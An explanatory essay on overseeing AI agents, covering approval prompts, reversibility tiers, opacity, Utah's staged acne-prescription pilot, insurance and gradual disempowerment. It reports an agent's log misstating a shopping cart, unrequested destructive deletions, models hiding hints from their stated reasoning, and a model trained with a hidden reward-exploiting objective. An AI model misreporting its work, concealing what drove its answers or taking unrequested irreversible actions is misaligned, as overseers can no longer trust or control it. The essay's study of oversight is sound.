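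Opponents of requiring human approval for every action argue that people start approving out of habit. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, Anthropic found serious harm the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose between the two, so the difference may partly reflect different kinds of work.

Approval requests often make careful review impossible. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it studied. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request didn't show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. A company that relies on such requests makes users responsible for decisions they aren't equipped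 to make.

As a compromise, users can approve a plan instead of each step. Claude Code users rejected plans far more often than single requests, which suggests that they read the plans. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that plans are among the most informative things an agent can show a user, while the most common requests show only a line of code. But a plan doesn't cover what the agent improvises, and the deletion at PocketOS, for example, would probably not have appeared in one.

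Reversibility resolves much of this dispute:

| Action | Example | Suitable review |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Changing a separate copy of some code | Let it go ahead, then run tests and check a sample |
| Possible to undo for a limited time | Deleting a database that stays recoverable for 48 hours | Let it start, and have a person check it before the time runs out |
| Impossible to undo, but minor | Spending $20 | Let it go ahead within a fixed limit |
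| Impossible to undo, and serious | Sending $400,000 to a new account | Have a person approve it first, with the consequences in front of them |

Reviewing only irreversible actions leaves people with far fewer decisions. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, reviewing all of them for three minutes each takes 500 hours. If only 0.8% are irreversible, as in Anthropic's data on tool calls, reviewing those takes four hours. The two sides already agree on much of this. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, and Mitchell and colleagues want to reserve human attention for decisions that need human judgement.

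Recognising which actions belong in the last row is difficult. Yan also built software that used a language model to sort an agent's tools by their consequences. The software failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have covered. System designers should therefore list the irreversible actions themselves and have the system assume that any action it can't classify is irreversible.

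Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, recommend that every request show whether the action can be undone. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, who reported checking more closely when the consequences were worse. People may be less careful than they report, since Wu, Wermke and colleagues found careless approvals among developers of potentially dangerous systems.

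### Four things opacity can hide

People who call an AI system a black box can mean different things. They may not know the reasons for one decision, such as why an agency refused a particular person's application. They may not know how the system behaves in general, such as how a cooling controller responds to hot weather. They may lack a record of its actions, such as which command deleted a database. Or they may not know who gave the agent its authority and who answers for the result.

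Different gaps in oversight need different remedies. Testing a system in many situations can reveal how it generally behaves without explaining any single decision, and a log can show exactly what an agent did without showing why. *Beyond accuracy* recommends making responsibility clear by recording who justifies a system's use, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action. Keeping these records is mostly paperwork and needs no research into neural networks.

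*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) also distinguishes systems that nobody can understand from those that a particular user can't. Robodebt's arithmetic was opaque only to people like Maria, whose letters left it out. A large neural network would remain complex whatever a letter said about it.

The sectors differ in what they need most:

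| Sector | Greatest need | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Record of actions | Tests check the code but don't show which commands the agent ran |
| Running a business | Record of actions | The bank balance doesn't show what the agent promised customers or told suppliers |
| Industrial plant | General behaviour | Engineers must know how the controller acts across all operating conditions |
| Payments | Responsibility | Who bears a loss depends largely on who authorised the payment |
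| Trading | General behaviour, including alongside other agents | Each order can look sensible while thousands of agents sell at once |
| Benefit and debt decisions | Reasons for one decision | The person needs something specific to dispute |
| The UAE's government services | Reasons and responsibility | One refusal can involve several agents, ministries and companies |
| Research | Record of methods and data | Other scientists can then test the result, as A-Lab's critics did |

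Most sectors also need some of the other safeguards. For example, explanations of individual decisions would not have exposed the discrimination in the Dutch benefit checks.

A record of actions is reliable only if it comes from the system that carried them out. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), one participant used an agent to order a pizza with garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items in the cart and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. Hossain and colleagues avoid this problem by recording the agent's commands and their effects directly instead of using the agent's own account.

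### Do a model's stated reasons reflect what drove its answer?

Language models can give fluent reasons for almost any decision, and many write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers check this reasoning by adding something to the prompt that influences the answer and seeing whether the model mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues showed models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then picked A more often on new questions, but their explanations gave plausible arguments for A and almost never mentioned the pattern.

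Models that reason at length also often leave out information that they used to reach an answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned this in its written reasoning only 25% of the time. DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

METR found a more encouraging result in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a hint was complicated enough that the model had to work through it, the model nearly always wrote down its steps. A model's written steps may therefore be fairly good evidence of how it solved a hard problem, but a short justification is weak evidence of why it preferred one option to another. All of these experiments used models now at least a year old.

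A model's stated reason can be useful even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its decision. Suppose the stated reason for refusing a subsidy is that the applicant's income is above the limit. An official can check the income and the limit, and if both are right, the refusal is justified. But true reasons can hide discrimination, as in the Dutch benefit checks. To look for it, the agency could submit the same applications under different names and compare the results.

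Interpretability research looks for the causes of an answer in the model's internal calculations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the size of the answer while another computed its last digit, 5. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described carrying the one, the standard school method.

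The method gave the researchers a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even a short prompt could take hours to analyse. At that speed, an agency couldn't use it to explain 1,200 decisions an hour. It could help investigate a serious accident, or study a model before anyone uses it.

Interpretability can also help reveal a model's general behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit known flaws in the systems that score AI answers, for example by putting chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, partly by using interpretability tools. The fourth team failed. Like most firms that buy an AI system, it could only talk to the model.

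### Do explanations help reviewers?

Explanations often give reviewers little help and can make them overconfident. *From model failure to system harm*, a paper on AI safety in healthcare, cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI system reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing clinicians an image-based explanation did not significantly protect them from the system's bad advice.

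Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues redesigned the record an agent shows of its work so that it listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors faster with the new design, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. In an earlier study, participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable.

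Explanations seem to work better when they point to evidence that the reviewer can check quickly. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant that gave citations for its answers to people reviewing cases that a court may decide without hearing from the defendant. Reviewers were 5.3 percentage points more accurate with the assistant and took 24–34% less time. The task was narrow and had a list of fixed requirements, so the result may not carry over to open-ended work such as choosing a research project.

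### Must tolerance for opacity fall as the stakes rise?

These cases don't fit the rule that higher stakes call for more explanation. Computer scientists could accept the machine-checked refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, one of the most important conjectures in their field, without knowing how the AI had found it. At Fadhili, AI agents control a process that handles a highly toxic gas, with a separate safety system in place. Robodebt's rule was easy to understand and still produced unlawful debts on a huge scale. In Europe, a woman won the right to an explanation over a phone contract worth €10 a month.

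Higher stakes require stronger assurance that a system will work safely. Explanations can provide some of that assurance, as can tests, limits, independent safety systems and the ability to undo mistakes. Higher stakes should therefore make people less tolerant of opacity only where these other sources are weak. They are weak when an agent chooses a ten-year research strategy, because nobody can test the choice beforehand or recover the time spent on it.

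The philosopher Alex John London defends opaque systems along similar lines in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it worked. Meanwhile, plausible theories have led doctors to use treatments that trials later showed to be useless or harmful. London concludes that a system with proven accuracy often serves patients better than a less accurate one that doctors can explain, as long as doctors use it only for tasks researchers have tested it on.

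Human review seems to help most when the reviewer knows something the original decision-maker didn't. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), a study of an AI system that interviews patients, gives some support for this. Experienced doctors reviewed and edited the system's notes from 60 simulated consultations, but couldn't ask the patients any more questions. Their edits improved the diagnosis in only 6.7% of cases and made it worse in 21.7%. When the notes came from less experienced doctors or from nurses and physician assistants, edits tended to improve the diagnosis.

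The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that an explanation added to an opaque model can't be completely accurate, because if it were, the explanation could replace the model. She also denies that models people can understand are usually less accurate. In her best-known example, three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted whether someone would be arrested again about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial score used in American courts. COMPAS can draw on more than 130 pieces of information, so a typing mistake in one of them can change a prisoner's score without anyone noticing.

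Rudin's argument is strongest for decisions based on a table of meaningful facts, such as income, age or payment history. It is much weaker for tasks like reading a lease or negotiating with a supplier, which a short list of rules can't handle. London's argument is strongest where people soon learn the right answer and can measure accuracy against it. For many agents, an organisation can follow both arguments by dividing the work between a model and fixed rules. In Hassan's application, a language model could find his income in the records, and a fixed rule could then compare it with the limit. An official would have one number to check, and Hassan could see immediately if it was wrong.

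Explanations matter more for public decisions than for engineering ones. If a cooling controller chooses good settings 99% of the time and its limits contain the effects of the rest, its owner can be satisfied with the average. If an agency decides 1,000 applications with 99% accuracy, ten people get the wrong answer, and the high average doesn't help them. They need the agency's reasons to find out that their decisions were wrong, which is partly why public law so often requires agencies to give reasons.

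Accuracy is also harder to prove in public decisions. Engineers can read the temperature of the water, but an agency often has only its officials' past judgements to compare with a model's. *Beyond accuracy* acknowledges this problem in its own experiment, which counted an answer as correct if it matched labels chosen by people, who might have been wrong. A model that always agreed with an agency's officials would repeat all their mistakes. Applicants who know why they were refused can expose some of those mistakes, because they know facts about their own lives that are missing from the agency's records.

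## Widening an agent's authority in stages, and taking it back

Human review takes a lot of time, so an organisation usually wants less of it once an agent has done well. Under staged authority, the organisation lets the agent do more, step by step, as evidence of its performance accumulates. Utah is trying this with an AI that prescribes acne medicine.

### Utah's acne pilot

Nolla Health, a New York company, opened its AI acne-prescription service to adults in Utah on October 5, 2026. A patient answers questions about their health and scans their face from five angles. The AI scores the acne, chooses a treatment and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. It can choose from only eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). It can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe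 acne medication in Utah* reports that the pilot also excludes people who are pregnant or have weakened immune systems.

| Stage | Patients | Review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two doctors approve each prescription before it goes out | 4 weeks |
| 2 | The next 400 | The AI sends prescriptions itself, and a doctor reviews every one afterwards | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Everyone after that | A doctor reviews at least 10% of prescriptions, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a doctor | Until the pilot ends |

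Accounts differ on how often the later reviews happen. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which quotes Nolla's description, reports at least weekly reviews in stage 2 and a monthly sample in stage 3. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports daily reviews and then a weekly sample. The interval matters because a fault that appears just after one review can affect every patient until the next.

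To reach the next stage, Nolla needs the state's written approval, at least 95% agreement between the AI and the doctors, and no serious harm to any patient. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) adds that the AI must not miss a single "hard stop", a patient it should send to a doctor because the drug is unsuitable. The minimum lengths of the earlier stages mean the final stage can't begin before the end of December 2026.

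Utah normally lets only licensed professionals prescribe, but it has agreed not to enforce those rules against this service for 12 months. The contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids Nolla from using its terms of service to avoid liability for harm. Federal law still applies, and the law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the app needs approval as a medical device. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, doubts that an AI practising alone can meet the standards required of doctors.

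Acne is a sensible place to start because the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and a patient can stop using a cream. The app costs about $5 a month, while a visit to a dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300. Nolla also had some evidence before it began. Its chief medical adviser said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that it had tested more than 10,000 cases, and the company says clinicians agreed with over 96% of the AI's recommendations.

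### What 500 clean cases prove

Suppose the AI makes a serious mistake with probability p for each patient, and the cases are independent. Its chance of getting through n patients without a serious mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest mistake rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The result is called the 95% upper bound. After 100 cases without a serious mistake, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and after 500, as high as 0.6%. The true rate might be far lower than these bounds. But if Nolla went on to treat 10,000 people, a rate of 0.6% would mean about 60 serious mistakes.

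The second stage is a much stronger test than the first. An AI that makes a serious mistake with 1% of patients has a 37% chance of handling 100 patients without a serious mistake, but less than a 1% chance of handling 500 without one.

Nolla can also meet the 95% standard if the doctors disagree with five of the first 100 prescriptions, even though the true rate of disagreement could then be around 10%. Many disagreements will be harmless, since two good doctors might choose different creams. The hard stops matter more for safety, and the pilot may test them very little. If 2% of applicants are pregnant, the first 500 will include about ten pregnant patients. An AI that misses a quarter of such patients could still catch all ten. Nolla could get much better evidence by submitting several hundred invented applications from pregnant patients and counting how many the AI turns away.

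A case also counts as clean only if the reviewers would have noticed a mistake. If they catch only half of the serious mistakes, the upper bound after 500 cases doubles to 1.2%. Having two doctors review each case independently helps, but only the first 100 patients get this double review.

Testing alone can't demonstrate the failure rates that dangerous machinery requires. A safety function at safety integrity level 3 may fail dangerously no more than once in ten million hours. By the statistical rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 30 million hours without a failure, or 3,400 years for one unit. A thousand identical units could do it in 3.4 years, provided they met a realistic variety of conditions, but an AI developer would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

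### When the record stops applying

After a model update, the count should in principle start again, because the new version may behave differently, as Claude Opus 5's successor did in Vending-Bench. But restarting after every small fix would make progress impossible. A company could instead run the new version on its stored cases and compare the answers. If it made no serious mistakes on ten thousand stored cases, the upper bound on its serious-mistake rate would fall to 0.03%, but only for the kinds of patient in those cases.

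New kinds of case cause a similar problem. Nolla's chief medical adviser hopes to offer the service to patients from the age of 13, and the company is exploring birth control. Success in treating adults' acne is little evidence that the AI would do well with either. Even within the current pilot, the AI could do worse with some groups of patients than its average suggests. If a group makes up 10% of patients, the first 500 patients include about 50 from that group. Even if the AI made no serious mistakes with those 50, its underlying rate of serious mistakes for the group could still be 6%.

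Rare disasters are the hardest to learn about from ordinary use. A payment agent that handles 5,000 invoices correctly in a year when nobody tries to defraud it has shown almost nothing about how it would handle fraud. Once criminals find a trick that works, they will repeat it, so the next 5,000 invoices won't resemble the last. Testers can deliberately look for such tricks. In Utah's earlier pilot with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions, outside testers found potential weaknesses under hostile use that ordinary patients had not exposed, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

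### What a safety case adds

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. For Nolla, the argument might run as follows:

1. The eight permitted drugs rarely cause serious harm, except to patients with certain conditions. Published drug trials support this.
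2. Fixed software, separate from the AI, blocks patients who report one of those conditions. Engineers can test every combination of answers.
3. The AI rarely chooses the wrong drug. The clean cases support this.
4. Doctors hear about side effects quickly enough to stop the treatment. The weekly check-ins with patients support this.

The clean cases now have to support only one step. If the AI wrongly approves at most 0.6% of unsuitable patients and a separate, fixed check misses one in 100 of those, at most six in 100,000 get through both. As with a plant's safety system, multiplying the rates gives too low a figure if one cause defeats both protections. For example, a patient who doesn't know she is pregnant will get past both the AI and the check.

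Writing the argument down also shows when it stops being valid. If Nolla added a pill to the list, step 1 would no longer hold, and everyone could see that before the first prescription. But the people who write a safety case want it to succeed. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that its safety case was full of errors, partly because those who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. Somebody independent should try to refute the argument. Utah has started using outside evaluators for its health pilots, according to Stevens's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026).

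### Tying approval to the amount at stake

Utah reduces review for the whole service at once. A bank could instead widen an agent's authority over small payments long before it does so for large ones. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) describes AAM/5C, a model meant to support such rules in large organisations. The AI proposes an action, and a separate program checks it against policies that people have written and signed. If the action complies, another component issues a short-lived permission that names a responsible person. A checkpoint verifies this permission before the action runs.

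The model lets an agent act alone only if someone can undo the action within five minutes. Everything else goes to a person. Applied strictly, this would stop a bank's agent from making almost any outgoing payment by itself, including a €20 refund. For banks, Goujon also proposes thresholds that combine the amount with the level of risk, but leaves each organisation to set them according to how much risk it accepts. They might look like this:

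| Amount | Easy to reverse, known recipient | Hard to reverse, known recipient | New recipient or other warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to €500 | Agent alone | Agent alone, up to €5,000 a day in total | One employee |
| €500 to €50,000 | Agent alone, with a check the same day | One employee | Two employees |
| Over €50,000 | One employee | Two employees | Two employees, after a call to a known number |

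Under these rules, the agent could move €10,000 between two accounts of the same customer, since the bank can move it back. It would need one employee's approval to send €10,000 to a regular supplier, and two employees' approval if the supplier's account number had changed. The daily total stops the agent from splitting a €40,000 payment into 80 small ones.

The bank can use the 3/n rule to estimate how much evidence a higher limit needs. After 500 clean payments, up to 0.6% of payments could be wrong. If each wrong payment loses the full €500, the expected loss is at most €3 per payment. With a €50,000 limit and the same evidence, that maximum would rise to €300. To bring the maximum back to €3, the bank would need 50,000 clean payments, which takes 500 days at 100 a day. Those payments should include large ones, because fraudsters put more effort into stealing €50,000 than €500.

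Nobody has yet shown that AAM/5C works in practice. Goujon describes the book as conceptual and its performance figures as targets. The AAM/5C checkpoint, like any payment limit, also misses mistakes that comply with the rules.

### Do insurers cover agents' mistakes?

Some insurers exclude AI mistakes from their policies, and others sell cover for them. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many US insurers, released optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. If an insurer adds one to a firm's general liability policy, the firm may have to pay the claim itself if, for example, its chatbot defames someone. The US insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion, which applies to almost any use of AI, for some of its professional and directors' liability policies.

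Firms can also buy insurance against an AI system's failures. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla began selling a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that can pay out if an AI performs much worse than it did when the insurer assessed it. Few insurers publish their prices, but a longer clean record should make cover cheaper because the insurer has to allow for fewer mistakes. If an agent makes 10,000 payments of $500 a year, the 3/n rule allows for up to 60 mistakes costing $30,000 after 500 clean cases, but only six costing $3,000 after 5,000 clean cases.

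Insurers have more reason to fear correlated failure, in which one fault affects many agents at once. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, their insurer expects to pay $10 million and will almost never pay more than $20 million. If all 1,000 firms use the same model and one fault would hit them all, the expected cost is still $10 million, but there is a 1% chance of having to pay $1 billion. So an insurer that could survive any single firm's loss might still refuse to cover agents.

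### Who can withdraw authority

Utah Code's *Regulatory mitigation agreements* allows the state to remove a company from a pilot immediately for breaking the terms. Nolla's authority also expires after a year unless the state renews it, so officials can let it end without having to find a reason to stop it.

The Doctronic pilot shows how hard it can be to agree on using such powers. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot because they feared the AI would renew prescriptions without enough medical oversight. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials refused because doctors were still approving every renewal. They added that the board's role was only advisory and that the state could cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.

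Both sides had a reasonable argument. The immediate danger was small while a doctor approved every renewal, but the plan was to reduce that review. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that the AI covers 192 drugs, including ones for diabetes and depression. Wrongly renewing one of those can do far more harm than wrongly renewing an acne cream. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious incidents, but it also had no robust evidence of benefits because it planned to measure most of them later. In July, KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon.

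The state narrowed the AI's authority by dropping two drugs, according to HealthDay. It also involved the board earlier in the acne pilot, where a board-chosen doctor oversees the reviews. Removing one drug or lowering one limit is much easier than ending a service, so staged authority works better when an organisation can also reduce it in small steps.

### Whether anyone can take over the work

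Legal power to switch off an agent is of little use if nobody else can do its job. Google could take its cooling AI offline because the old automation still worked, but an office that has replaced its staff has no such fallback. Suppose an agency had 60 officials deciding 1,200 applications a day and cut them to 12 after agents took over. If it then had to stop the agents, the 12 could decide 240 a day, and the backlog would grow by 960 every working day. After six months of hiring and training, the backlog would be about 115,000. Even with 70 officials, clearing it would take more than two years. An agency in that position would be tempted to keep a faulty agent running.

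Keeping all 60 officials would defeat much of the purpose of using agents. A cheaper precaution is to have some staff keep deciding ordinary cases, train others who could return at short notice, and switch the agents off for a day now and then to see what happens.

Staff who remain may also lose their skills. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

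The study included 1,443 patients but did not assign them at random, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall. All the doctors were experienced, so trainees might lose more of the skill, or never gain it. Nolla argues that its app would free dermatologists to treat melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. This would be a benefit, but young dermatologists may need to see plenty of ordinary skin before they can recognise the exceptions.

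Withdrawing an agent is harder still when many organisations depend on the same few suppliers. If ten hospitals use the same company's agent and a regulator suspends it, all ten need extra staff on the same day and can't borrow them from one another. A fault in a shared product can also affect many customers at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. A second supplier helps only if the customer has already tested that supplier's agent, because cases the first agent handled without error don't count towards the second agent's record.

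Competition can stop a firm from withdrawing an agent even when it has the staff to replace it. Suppose a shop handles orders for $6 each with an agent and $10 each with people. It can't easily go back to people if rivals with the same $6 costs charge customers $8, because it would lose $2 on every order while they earned $2. So the shop might tolerate more mistakes than it would like. A rule that requires every firm to keep some trained staff would raise everyone's costs, but no firm would lose customers by obeying it.

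### Could many reasonable delegations add up to a loss of control?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend these worries to society as a whole. They argue that people could lose control over their own future without any AI seizing power or any sudden leap in AI capabilities. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
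2. Each time an institution replaces people with AI, it depends on them a little less. The people replaced lose some of their power to bargain, object or refuse.
3. Institutions that decline to do this fall behind those that do it, so good intentions aren't enough to stop the process.
4. Losses in one area weaken people's position in others. Companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and a government that no longer needs workers' taxes has less reason to resist.
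5. People may keep the right to vote and to switch systems off, but become unable to use those rights effectively. If this becomes permanent, the paper considers it an existential catastrophe.

Parts of this have already happened on a small scale. Robodebt, for example, replaced officers who could have refused to send a false debt notice. Staged authority doesn't protect against the wider problem, because each pilot tests only whether one system makes mistakes. All of Utah's health pilots could pass while the state gradually lost the doctors it would need to end the pilots.

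One reply concerns the assumption that AI keeps advancing steadily throughout. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) says gradual accounts, including Kulveit's, share this premise, and criticises two of them. If mass unemployment or a series of failures interrupted the process, people would have opportunities to change course, but they might not take them. Australia's government, for example, continued Robodebt despite years of warnings.

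Another reply is that governments can share out the wealth AI produces. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a path in which people lose their jobs and then can't afford basic needs. It suggests managing how AI enters society and making sure those needs are met. This would prevent poverty, but someone who lives on a government payment has less power than someone whose work the government needs, and a later government could cut the payment.

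Optimists can also answer that AI will make ordinary people more powerful. An agent that reads every proposed law and warns its user about the harmful ones could do more for that person than a lobbyist does today. That benefit depends on whose instructions the agent follows and whether the user can replace it. The banks that block their customers' agents while developing their own show that companies will compete over both.

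Governments that live on oil money instead of taxes are often less accountable to their citizens, which fits the argument. But Norway found oil in 1969 and remained a democracy, probably in large part because it already had strong courts, parties and elections. By analogy, people would have the best chance of keeping control if they settled the rules while institutions still depended on people.

Kulveit and colleagues make a better case that this could happen than that it will. Few of the delegations in Utah, the UAE or the banks have gone far enough to test their argument. Governments could start measuring the risk at modest cost by recording, for each service that agents run, how many cases staff could handle within a week if the agents stopped, how many suppliers could replace them, and when anyone last tried it. If the number of cases staff could handle kept falling across many services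 at once, governments would have early evidence for the argument while they could still hire people back.
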